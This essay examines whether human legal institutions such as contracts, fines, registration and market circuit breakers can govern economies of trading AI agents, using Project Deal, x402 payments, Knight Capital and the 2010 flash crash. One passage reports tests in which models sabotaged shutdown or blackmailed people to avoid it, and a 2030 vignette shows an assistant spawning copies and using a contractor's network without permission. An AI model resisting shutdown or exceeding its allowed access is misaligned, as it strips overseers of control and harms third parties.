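# Human legal institutions as models for economies of AI agents

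## Agent economies, legal institutions and the argument from analogy

An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another, usually on behalf of people or firms. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. These agents now shop for consumers, buy data and computing power for software developers, and negotiate prices. Proposals for governing this trade often start from existing human institutions: registration, the law of agency and contract, liability, courts, reputation and competition law. Each of these relies on facts about the people who use it, and those facts may not hold for software.

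### A bicycle sold by software

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small example, a one-week classified market for 69 employees of its San Francisco office in which copies of its model Claude did all the trading. In an interview of less than ten minutes, each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and on what terms. Each had a budget of $100. After the interviews, nobody could intervene. In one trade, an agent acting for an employee called Rowan advertised for a bicycle, and Celine's agent offered a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of repair, for around $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent agreed.

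Those few messages depend on five legal institutions. Property law lets Celine own the bike and transfer it to Rowan. Contract law makes the agreement at $65 binding on both sides, although neither the bike nor the money has changed hands. Agency law binds Rowan and Celine to a promise that their agents made for them. A system of identity lets each side know whose agent it is dealing with. Enforcement allows someone to make Celine deliver or pay if she keeps the bike or the latch turns out to be beyond repair.

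In this market the employer, Anthropic, stood in for nearly all legal institutions. It knew every participant, ran the agents on both sides, promised that the agreed exchanges would take place and settled the balances by gift card. The company concludes that the policy and legal frameworks for such trade "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong if it means that no law applies. Property and contract law already cover Rowan and Celine, but it remains unsettled how those laws treat a bargain that neither person made or saw.

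A principal is the person or firm for whom an agent acts, so Rowan and Celine are the principals here. The word "agent" has both a legal and a technical meaning. A legal agent can bind a principal in law and owes the principal duties, such as loyalty. An AI agent is not automatically a legal agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents have no legal personhood and no standing to bring a case, even though they may take actions that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a person took them. The textbook definition that Kolt adopts requires an agent to persist over a long period. Many legal institutions rest on the same assumption about the people they govern, but it is often doubtful for software.

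### The trade and its machinery in 2026

Outside Anthropic's office, agents make many payments, most of them tiny. Much of the available data concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of requesting it. A developer loads an agent's wallet with stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar), and the agent spends them as it works. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for Base, a blockchain that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase incubated. The cumulative number of x402 payments on Base rose from roughly 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

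These counts overstate real trade, probably by a lot. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. They classed 21.20% of the settlements as fictitious and another 63.78% as transfers within a cluster of linked accounts. The remaining 15% or so, about 20 million payments, could be trade between unrelated parties. A few accounts dominate this smaller market.

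By contrast, Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, attributes the growth of consumer trade to mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse. Roberts also describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. On that single instruction, the agent buys images, music, a script and advertising space from different sellers, and the principal does not approve the purchases individually.

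Several technical standards carry this traffic. Two general ones, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let an agent exchange messages with outside tools and with other agents. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the more specialised ones:

| Task | Standards | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with a shop | Universal Commerce Protocol; Agentic Commerce Protocol | Give agents and merchants a common way to exchange product information and, in some cases, to complete a purchase |
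| Show who is calling | Web Bot Auth; Trusted Agent Protocol | Let an agent sign its web requests, and state whether it is browsing or paying |
| Prove what the user approved | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2); Verifiable Intent | Record the user's limits in signed "mandates" and tie them to the final payment |
| Pay for a digital service | x402; Machine Payments Protocol | Let a server answer a request with a demand for payment, and deliver once it has proof of payment |

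*Paying to Know* (2026), a paper on markets for product information, distinguishes between the two best-known standards. x402 settles individual requests, while AP2 establishes that a purchase reflects its owner's intent and identifies who is accountable for it. Compared with the bicycle sale, the standards cover parts of identity and agency fairly well but do much less for enforcement. AAIF's list of tasks does not include handling disputes, and AAIF concedes that a system that cannot explain or reverse a payment is not ready to act for people at scale.

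### Designed and accidental economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked markets among AI agents a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox economy is intentional if someone designs it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it arises as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the human economy outside, and vice versa.

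Project Deal was intentional, and it included both ends of the permeability scale. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side, but participants exchanged goods on the basis of only one. Foolish purchases in the other three cost nobody anything, while in the fourth an employee received a second copy of a snowboard he already owned. The x402 market is closer to being emergent and permeable, since no one designed it as a whole and its money can be converted into ordinary dollars. An economy can also be partly sealed by accident. Tomašev and colleagues allow that practical difficulties in trade between people and AIs might produce some separation, and the many websites that block automated visitors may be a mild case.

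Tomašev and colleagues forecast that, unless something changes, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge without anyone planning it. A more sheltered design would require coordination, because permeability results from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to a market, and no single actor controls it. Permeability matters for the choice of legal model because the designer of a sealed market can write its rules before trading begins, and can make them as unlike human law as seems useful. But a fully permeable, emergent agent economy is, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, equivalent to AI agents taking part in the existing economy, which human law already governs.

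### What markets presuppose

The amount of law that markets depend on can be hard to see, because people who trade every day seldom have to think about it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this law for economists, whose models tend to take it as given. Voluntary trade requires property rights, and trade that stretches over time or passes through intermediaries also requires contract and agency law. Firms exist because corporate law creates them. Regulators who correct market failures rely on further law, including fines, licences and duties to disclose. Private arrangements also support trade. Well before the modern regulatory state existed, merchants kept records of one another's conduct and formed clubs that could exclude cheats.

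Hadfield and Koh give the most history for identity, the least visible item on the list. They argue that a person's legal identity is itself a construct, which became necessary once trade and cities grew beyond circles of acquaintances. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to tax and conscript its subjects. In ancient Athens, a man needed registered citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue and be sued in its courts, which is one reason others are willing to contract with them. AI agents have no equivalent infrastructure. A register of agents is the obvious counterpart, but agents can be copied, which complicates registration.

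All these regimes were built, in Hadfield and Koh's phrase, "by and for human agents", and they infer that AI agents will need new digital institutions. The inference is plausible but incomplete, because an institution that people made for themselves may still work for other users. Corporations have no body or conscience, yet they own property, make contracts and appear in court. Kolt raises the same point against the view that human law cannot cope with superhuman entities, and judges the law's record with corporations and governments to be mixed. An institution's origin is therefore weak evidence of whether it will suit AI agents, which has to be judged by how the institution works.

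### How an argument from analogy works

Proposals to govern AI agents by familiar legal means usually rest on an argument from analogy. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Among people, a certain institution has a certain effect.
2. It has that effect because certain conditions hold.
3. Those conditions also hold among AI agents.
4. So the institution will have the same effect among AI agents.

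The second step refers to an enabling condition, which is a fact about the participants without which the institution does not work. The first step is often common knowledge, which makes the whole argument seem more credible than the third step may warrant. A general resemblance between agents and people does little to support the argument. An AI agent may negotiate in fluent English and still lack the one property on which the institution depends, and a corporation may have that property even though it hardly resembles a person.

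Take the fine, one of the simplest legal institutions. Suppose that a grain merchant can gain $500 by giving short weight, and that inspectors catch one such fraud in four. If the merchant cares only about money, a fine deters the fraud when its expected cost exceeds the gain, so it must be more than $2,000. But a court cannot collect what the merchant does not have. If the merchant owns only $1,000, a fine of any size has an expected cost of at most $250, and cheating pays. The merchant's future can make up the difference. If being caught also drives away customers worth $1,500 in later profit, the expected loss rises to a quarter of $2,500, or $625, and honesty pays again. In symbols, the fine deters when

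*p* × (min(*F*, *A*) + *V*) > *g*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* the fine, *A* the merchant's assets, *V* the future income at risk and *g* the gain from cheating.

This example depends on at least four conditions. The merchant owns assets that a court can seize. The merchant remembers the penalty, or has heard of other people's, and takes it into account. The merchant remains the same person over time, so whoever pays the penalty also decides whether to cheat next time. The merchant also values future income; otherwise *V* would be zero.

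None of the four is guaranteed for an AI agent. Its wallet may hold a few dollars that belong to someone else. Hadfield and Koh note that if the law made agents legal persons, it would also have to require them to hold assets a court could seize. An agent's memory may be a file the operator can delete. The operator can also shut down the program that cheated and replace it with another. As for future income, Kolt doubts whether the threat of sanctions would deter AI agents at all, since the content and structure of their motivations may differ markedly from those of people and corporations.

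The law could instead fine the principal, the person or firm behind the agent. Principals normally own assets and care about future income, so the analogy holds for them even where it fails for the software. Corporations suggest that this can work, because a company's assets last and the people who run it usually have something to lose when it pays a fine. But fining the principal requires that someone can trace the act to the principal and that the principal could have prevented it. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, and instructions to agents are becoming steadily more general.

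The second step of the argument can also go wrong. The merchant in the example is the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. Kolt contrasts this figure with the view of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom people in a working legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct, not just as threats of penalties. If most merchants give full weight because they accept the rule, the fine has less effect than it appears to, and the institution depends on the merchants' attitude. Kolt treats it as an open question whether developers can build agents with such an attitude. Uncertainty about why an institution works among people limits what can be inferred from any human precedent.

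### Four differences between agents and people

AI agents differ from people in four ways that affect the conditions almost all of these institutions need in order to work. Agents act faster, operators can copy them, functions that are united in a person are separate in an agent, and agents may have no personal stake in what they do.

Speed matters because most legal remedies come after the event. Tomašev and colleagues argue that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans often won't be able to oversee them in real time and guardrails must be in place beforehand. The payment data show a modest version of the same tendency toward speed. In late 2025, according to Grigera Naón, the median gap between the first deposit into a new wallet and the first payment out of it was 73 days. By the third quarter of 2026 it was only 18 minutes.

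A person can be in only one place and cannot be duplicated, but an operator can run one model as a thousand agents, or replace an agent that has a bad record with an identical one that has none. Hadfield and Koh also warn that copies of the same agent, working in different firms, will make correlated mistakes. Human variety gives markets some protection because the independent mistakes of many people tend to cancel out, but correlated mistakes do not.

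The separation of functions is less familiar. A human trader's skill, memory, control of the account and authority to act all belong to one person, so a court with power over that person can reach all of them. In an AI agent, the skill lies in a model that a developer trained, the memory may sit in a separate database, a payment company may hold the account, and the authority may consist of a signed mandate. Anyone with access can change one part without changing the others. In some runs of its office market, Anthropic randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept their instructions the same. Celine's folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the selling model and $38 with Haiku, although a check of names and permissions would have shown the same seller both times.

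The lack of a personal stake is the hardest of the four to establish. One employee in Project Deal told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, enthusiastically explaining why it wanted them. The money came out of her budget, though, and a worse bargain would have left Claude no poorer. But Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, as if each had something to lose. They also report conflicting research on whether language models have stable preferences. Even if an agent resists shutdown, a fine is of little use unless the agent also responds to losing money, and does so reliably enough for a legislator to set the amount.

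## Speed: what happens between a harm and its remedy

Suppose the folding bike collapses on its first ride and Rowan takes Celine to court. The case might last a year, but Rowan's loss stays at $65 because Celine had only one bike to sell. A slow court is tolerable when harm accumulates slowly. If an AI agent sold faulty data to a thousand buyers a minute, it would make more than half a billion bad sales before the same court, applying the same law, reached a judgment.

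In enforcement, someone detects a harmful act, a person or body with authority judges it, and a remedy stops the conduct, reverses it or compensates the victim. The remedy delay is the time from the harmful act until something stops or corrects it. Two people rarely do much business with each other during the months a dispute lasts, but two AI agents could make millions of deals in that time.

### How loss grows with delay

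A simple formula connects the delay with the damage:

loss = min(*B*, *r* × *q* × *l* × *D*)

Here *r* is the number of deals per second, *q* the share of deals that do harm, *l* the average loss per harmful deal, and *D* the delay before the remedy, in seconds. *B* is the money at risk, which caps the loss.

If an agent makes ten deals a second and 1% of them cause $5 of harm each, it causes losses of 50 cents a second, or $1,800 an hour. If only a two-year lawsuit stops the agent, the losses reach about $31.5 million, unless *B* is smaller. A human trader who makes ten deals a day with the same error rate would cause losses of $365 over the same two years. Someone would have to stop the agent after about twelve minutes to keep its losses to $365.

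A small *B* can limit a loss without a court. If an agent wastes its principal's money and has only $400 in its wallet, the loss ends after 800 seconds even if no one notices. But a small wallet protects only the principal who funded it. If the agent is a dishonest seller, *B* is whatever its customers can spend, and if the agent trades on credit, *B* may be far larger than its balance.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the loss. Cheated customers often leave long before a court rules, and a judge can order a seller to stop before the trial, so two years is close to a worst case. But a burst of bad trades can move prices and draw in other traders, which makes the loss grow faster than in proportion to time.

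Financial markets show how long harms and their remedies take in practice, because software there has traded faster than people for many years. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, sets out the facts. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together, and their staff reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by the SEC adviser Berman, describes the inquiry itself.

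| Time elapsed | Stage reached | Loss at 50 cents a second, if nothing stopped it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ minutes | An automatic pause interrupts the steepest fall in futures prices (2010) | $134 |
| 45 minutes | Knight's software stops sending orders (2012) | $1,350 |
| 12 days | Regulators publish a preliminary report on the flash crash | about $518,000 |
| 147 days | Regulators publish their explanation of the flash crash | about $6.4 million |
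| 14½ months | The SEC issues its order against Knight | about $19 million |

Establishing what had happened took up much of the inquiry into the flash crash. Futures on the main share index traded on a single exchange, and Berman recalls that the CFTC assembled the data in a few weeks. Shares traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated team needed three months to combine their records. In trade between AI agents, the evidence about one bad purchase may be similarly spread among a model developer, a wallet company, a merchant and the agent's operator, so collecting it could take up most of *D*.

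### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It used a program called a router to split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. Before a new trading programme opened on 1 August, Knight updated the router and reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code in place. In 2005 it had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

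A technician copied the update to seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that exchanges had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million.

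In the terms of the formula, Knight made roughly 1,500 trades a second, nearly all of them mistaken, at an average loss of about $115, for 2,700 seconds. (The averages hide a good deal, since the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the positions.)

Detection accounted for little of the delay. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, but senior employees saw a large position building up in one account as soon as trading began. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and because the account collected trades from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight then removed the new program from the seven servers that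 had been working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Human oversight took 45 minutes here, even under unusually good conditions. The people watching worked for the firm that was losing the money, had authority to disconnect the router, and did not have to persuade a judge. A customer who suspects that a stranger's agent is cheating has none of these advantages.

An automatic limit would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to the program that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the router in about a second. If losses had grown in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost around $140,000.

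The law already required such a limit. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial thresholds. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review largely listed existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also ignored a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The rule was meant to prevent harm, but the SEC could enforce it only by ordinary legal means, more than a year after the harm occurred.

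### The flash crash, step by step

Knight's error came from one firm, which could end it by disconnecting one system. The flash crash arose from the interaction of many firms. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $50,000 at the time and traded only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The joint report gives the following sequence, in New York time:

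1. By 2:30 p.m., worry about European government debt had pushed share prices down, and the volume of offers to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to supply 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, at any price. When the company had last made a sale of this size, partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.
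3. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very quickly and seldom holds much for long, bought some of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 again, and the price fell by about 3%.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, these traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
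5. At 2:45:28, CME's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed, and then rose, although the mutual fund company's program went on selling until about 2:51.
6. In the share market, many firms' systems had stopped trading because prices had moved too far. With few buyers left, some shares changed hands for a cent, while others sold for $100,000.
7. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

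The selling program sold faster as trading volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. If trading rose from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's target rose from 900 to 1,800, even when the extra volume came from fast traders selling to one another. A person watching the price might have slowed down. The mutual fund company could have sold that way, but it chose a program that ignored price.

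Tomašev and colleagues reasonably cite the crash as a case in which automated traders produced a catastrophe that nobody foresaw, but the fast traders did nothing unusual. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 accounts classed as high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. Deterrence works badly here because the damage came from traders behaving normally in abnormal conditions, so a regulator looking for a fast trader who had departed from normal conduct would have found none.

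The same data help to explain why a pause of five seconds might work. The fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company was selling 75,000. Buyers with more money and a longer horizon were needed, and they were slower to react. CME's safeguard applied to "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. It paused the market if a cascade of these orders was about to push the price more than six index points, roughly 0.6%. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set a single price for the restart.

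CME Group, the exchange's owner, points out that futures stopped falling at the pause while the share market, which had no such pause, continued to fall. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and the pause may not explain the difference, because futures traded in one place and shares in many, and prices may already have dropped far enough to attract buyers. Still, futures prices turned within seconds of the pause, and this is the most direct evidence available that a very short halt can help.

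The share market had pauses too, but they were not coordinated. Each trading firm had programmed its own systems to stop when prices moved beyond certain thresholds. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together the stops removed most of the buyers. Berman notes that nobody in the market put up about $25 million to buy Procter & Gamble shares at a 23% discount, and that the price fell another 13 points before recovering. The firms told investigators that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

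Cancelling the trades afterwards was quick by legal standards and rather arbitrary. According to the SEC, officials from the exchanges agreed as the markets closed to cancel any trade at a price at least 60% away from the last one at or before 2:40 p.m. If a share had stood at $40, they would cancel a sale at $15 but not one at $17. The prospect of cancellation also did harm during the crash. A firm that bought a falling share and sold something else to balance the risk would have been left with only the sale if an exchange cancelled the purchase. Firms told investigators that they had weighed this danger when deciding whether to keep trading.

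### Brakes for fast markets

After the crash, the SEC approved a circuit breaker that paused trading in a share everywhere if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rule covered the S&P 500 at first and soon about a thousand large companies. In the first few months it halted trading in about a dozen stocks. Berman judged the pilot a success but added that a halt addresses a symptom, the erratic price, and may not address the cause.

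Halting trade on one exchange does little if orders can go to another. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share. According to CME Group, after the mechanism took effect for Procter & Gamble and the consulting firm Accenture, brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

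Price bands restrict trading less than halts do, because an exchange rejects trades outside a range around a recent price but lets trading inside the range continue. In 2010 a band would have ruled out trades at a cent, leaving officials with fewer trades to cancel. However, bands and halts both react to prices, and a firm can ruin itself without moving prices very far. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, and the SEC found that in 37 of them the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A 10% threshold would therefore probably have missed much of Knight's loss. Pre-trade limits like those Rule 15c3-5 requires address this problem because they apply to a firm's orders before they reach the market.

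Batch auctions reduce the advantage of being slightly faster than other traders. On most exchanges, a computer matches orders one at a time in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy at the old price from a slower one who has not yet updated an offer. Traders call this "sniping." Kirilenko and colleagues found that on the days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders had been net buyers, which is consistent with sniping. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim propose that exchanges instead collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at a single price. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival benefits only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise, both orders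 enter the same auction and compete on price.

CME restarted trading on the day of the crash with an auction of this kind. Its apparent success supports using batch auctions to reopen a disorderly market, but it is weak evidence for running a whole market that way.

New rules can also create new failures. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) presents evidence that market regulation produced mini flash crashes, which are sudden jumps and recoveries in the price of a single stock. Observers had blamed them on high-frequency trading. One of the two types in the study starts with an intermarket sweep order, which US rules allow a trader to send to an exchange without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. This is an exception to rules meant to protect investors from bad prices across linked exchanges. Software that trades in milliseconds can use it to exhaust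 one exchange's offers before anyone reacts.

### Which agent markets could use these brakes

The success of these measures among trading programs is better evidence for AI agents than any precedent from human courts, since the participants in both cases act faster than people. But the measures have enabling conditions of their own. A halt needs a central venue, or several that will stop together. A price band needs a reference price. Cancellation needs settlement that someone can reverse, and in 2010 it helped that share trades took several days to settle. Markets for AI agents meet these conditions unevenly:

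| Market | Central venue | Reference price | Reversible settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares in 2010 | Several linked exchanges | Yes, recent trades | Yes |
| Anthropic's office market | Yes | No, mostly one-off second-hand goods | Yes, the company settled balances itself |
| x402 payments for online services | No, each server sets its own terms | Sometimes, for standard services | Rarely, since the buyer receives the service at once |
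| Consumer purchases by card | No, although card companies see many payments | Often, for branded goods | Often, through refunds and disputed charges |
| Negotiated deals between firms' agents | Usually not | Usually not | Only if the contract provides for it |

Pre-trade limits transfer best to AI agents, because they require only a company that can block an agent's payments. A wallet company or card network can refuse a payment above a cap without knowing what a fair price would be. The operator should have a total cap in addition to the cap on each agent, just as Rule 15c3-5 requires thresholds for a broker as a whole. Otherwise, an operator with a thousand agents capped at $400 each could still lose $400,000. The wallet company or card network can add up an operator's exposure only if it knows which agents belong to that operator.

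Circuit breakers transfer much less well. An exchange can halt trading because its members have agreed to rules that allow it, but no one has similar authority across an open network of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses a report on multi-agent systems from Australia's industry department, which lists a network-wide halt as an open problem. Operators have no forum for agreeing on when to stop, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who triggered a halt. If the halt made other people's agents miss deadlines, their owners might sue. A marketplace can solve this for its own users by writing the power to halt into its terms, but activity may then move elsewhere during a halt, as orders did when New York halted trading in 2010.

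Reversibility is easier to build, but it slows payment. A wallet company could hold each payment for an hour before passing it on. In the earlier example, a victim who noticed within the hour could recover up to $1,800 without a lawsuit. The delay would suit a $400 advertising campaign better than a ten-cent request for data, where the seller has already delivered something the buyer cannot give back.

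Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency. Agents could then trade with one another at full speed while regulators controlled the exchange of that currency for ordinary money, which would make a crash in the agent economy less likely to spread. This reduces *B* for everybody outside that economy, but it depends on people agreeing to use the currency, and the x402 market already runs on digital dollars.

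### High-frequency negotiation

Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to speed up bargaining. In what they call high-frequency negotiation, personal assistants would haggle constantly for their owners, who would prefer faster and faster assistants in the hope of better deals. In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistants could agree that one owner will pay the other to accept a different place.

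The comparison with share trading partly holds. Speed is valuable on an exchange because many traders see the same news and only the first can take an offer made before it. The holiday booking works the same way if the owner of the accommodation accepts the first adequate bid. The owner could end the race by holding a small batch auction, collecting bids for a minute and then choosing among them. The comparison fails for sales like that of the folding bike, where Rowan's agent gains nothing by answering a millisecond sooner because no rival is trying to answer first.

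In such one-to-one bargaining, speed makes it easier to hold out. People settle partly because haggling is tiring and they have other things to do, whereas an agent needs almost no time or computing power to send another message. Hadfield and Koh describe a related danger. A negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are can often get you better terms, and an owner can choose an agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. If both sides send less eager agents, they may lose the gain they were bargaining over. Suppose Celine would accept $50 for the bike and Rowan would pay $70, so a sale would create $20 of value. If each tells an agent to insist on at least $15 of it, the agents will never agree, however many offers they exchange. Limiting the number of rounds would save computing power but would not produce a sale.

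More capable assistants also tend to get better terms, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that very frequent bargaining would compound the advantage. An extra 20 cents per deal is barely noticeable over ten deals a year, but over ten thousand it adds up to $2,000. A circuit breaker would not detect this, because prices need not move sharply.

High-frequency negotiation is still largely a forecast, and so is the crash that might come with it. But the 2010 crash shows how one could happen. An agent that treats a flurry of offers as proof of demand would repeat the selling program's mistake. Agents could also all withdraw when prices look strange, as traders did in the share market, particularly if many of the agents were copies of one model.

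### Checking the law before each act

Spending caps and price bands limit the size of a mistake, but they don't prevent unlawful deals within those limits. An agent with a $400 cap could still buy stolen data for $5. Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which checks each act against legal rules when the agent attempts it, before it takes effect.

Under this design, an operator first enters the agent in a register that ties it to a legal person. The operator then attaches "smart legal instruments", documents that state what the agent may do, with one version for people and another for machines. The instruments can also refer to legislation and court decisions as they stand when the agent acts. A component called the legal interlock sits between the agent and the outside world. It compares each proposed act with the instruments and returns a verdict, which is usually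 to allow the act, deny it or refer it to a responsible person.

The granola bar maker's agent from the Mastercard demonstration might have a mandate that lets it spend up to $400 on advertising and a contract with a website that forbids medical claims. The interlock would allow it to buy a licensed photograph for $60, deny an advertisement saying that the bars cure diabetes, and refer a request to spend $450 to someone at the company. Ordinary code can check the spending limit, but the ban on medical claims requires interpreting language. For such clauses, Blycha and colleagues provide a separate "semantic evaluator", which can make mistakes.

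Even a good check would leave work for the courts. If the interlock stopped 95% of harmful deals in the earlier example, the rest would cost almost $1.6 million over two years. Referring deals to people can also create more work than one person can do. At ten deals a second, an agent that refers one deal in a thousand produces 36 requests an hour. If a careful review takes five minutes, every hour of trading creates three hours of review. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that how to present decisions to people at this volume remains unsolved. Their system would record a hasty approval and attribute it to the person who gave it, but would not prevent it.

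Some checks also happen after the fact. When two agents deal with each other, each side's interlock reports which version of their contract it applied and what verdict it reached. For most acts, a central system compares these reports and detects any disagreement only after the deal is done. The parties can require both interlocks to approve certain classes of act in advance, but those acts must then wait for both approvals. They can also encrypt their dealings, but the central system then cannot detect harmful patterns that appear only in the content of many transactions.

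Withdrawing an agent's authority may also take time. An interlock that loses its connection continues to apply the last instructions it received, within limits the instruments set. If the time limit were an hour, the remedy delay for a disconnected agent could also be an hour, and the agent in the example could do another $1,800 of damage after its operator revoked its permission.

The design binds only those who take part. Members can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but a determined operator can run agents elsewhere, and outsiders harmed by a deal must rely on ordinary law. Blycha and colleagues concede that poor drafting is another risk, and Knight's unconnected limit shows how a sound rule can fail when it is badly implemented. An "allow" verdict would not bind a judge who later read the law differently.

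There is no empirical evidence yet that the architecture reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues describe their statements about prevention as design claims, which still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare agents under the architecture with agents under existing controls, but have not published the results. They also haven't published measurements of how long each check takes. If an agent makes ten deals a second, one after another, a check that took a full second would limit it to at most one deal a second and reduce the expected loss by at least 90%, even if the interlock never denied anything.

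## Identity: who acted when agents can be copied

A wallet company can cap an operator's total spending only if it knows which agents belong to that operator. Courts and creditors need the same kind of knowledge about people, and they get it from legal identity. A person with a legal identity can own property, sue and be sued, and others can attach records to that identity, such as debts, convictions or credit scores. Hadfield and Koh point out that even private credit rating agencies could not function without legal systems of identity and registration.

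### What names and bodies do for people

States built those systems for their own purposes. The Qin dynasty, for example, used surnames to keep track of taxpayers and conscripts. In Athens, even a man born to two Athenian parents had to be registered in his father's village unit before the law treated him as a citizen. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds the example of the Philippines, where Spanish administrators handed out catalogues of approved surnames arranged by province, so that any clerk could tell from a person's name where they came from.

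A name was useful to a tax collector because it identified a person with a body, which nobody can copy or divide and which an official can find and lock up. People also outlive most debts and lawsuits, and when a debtor dies, creditors can claim against the estate. Firms have no bodies, but they change slowly enough for a register to track them, and the law has rules about who takes over the debts when firms merge or divide.

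Software agents change much faster and at almost no cost. An operator can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) alone, with the instructions, or with both the instructions and the entire memory, so some copies resemble the original far more than others. An agent can split a job among helpers built on other companies' models, and several agents can merge their memories into one successor. Over the years, an agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains. An operator can also delete an agent seconds after it acts, leaving nobody to question and no estate to claim against. Seizing the hardware would not help, since a single conversation may run on chips in several data centres.

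Arbel and colleagues illustrate the result with a story set in 2030. A household asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

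### A hundred copies and one debt

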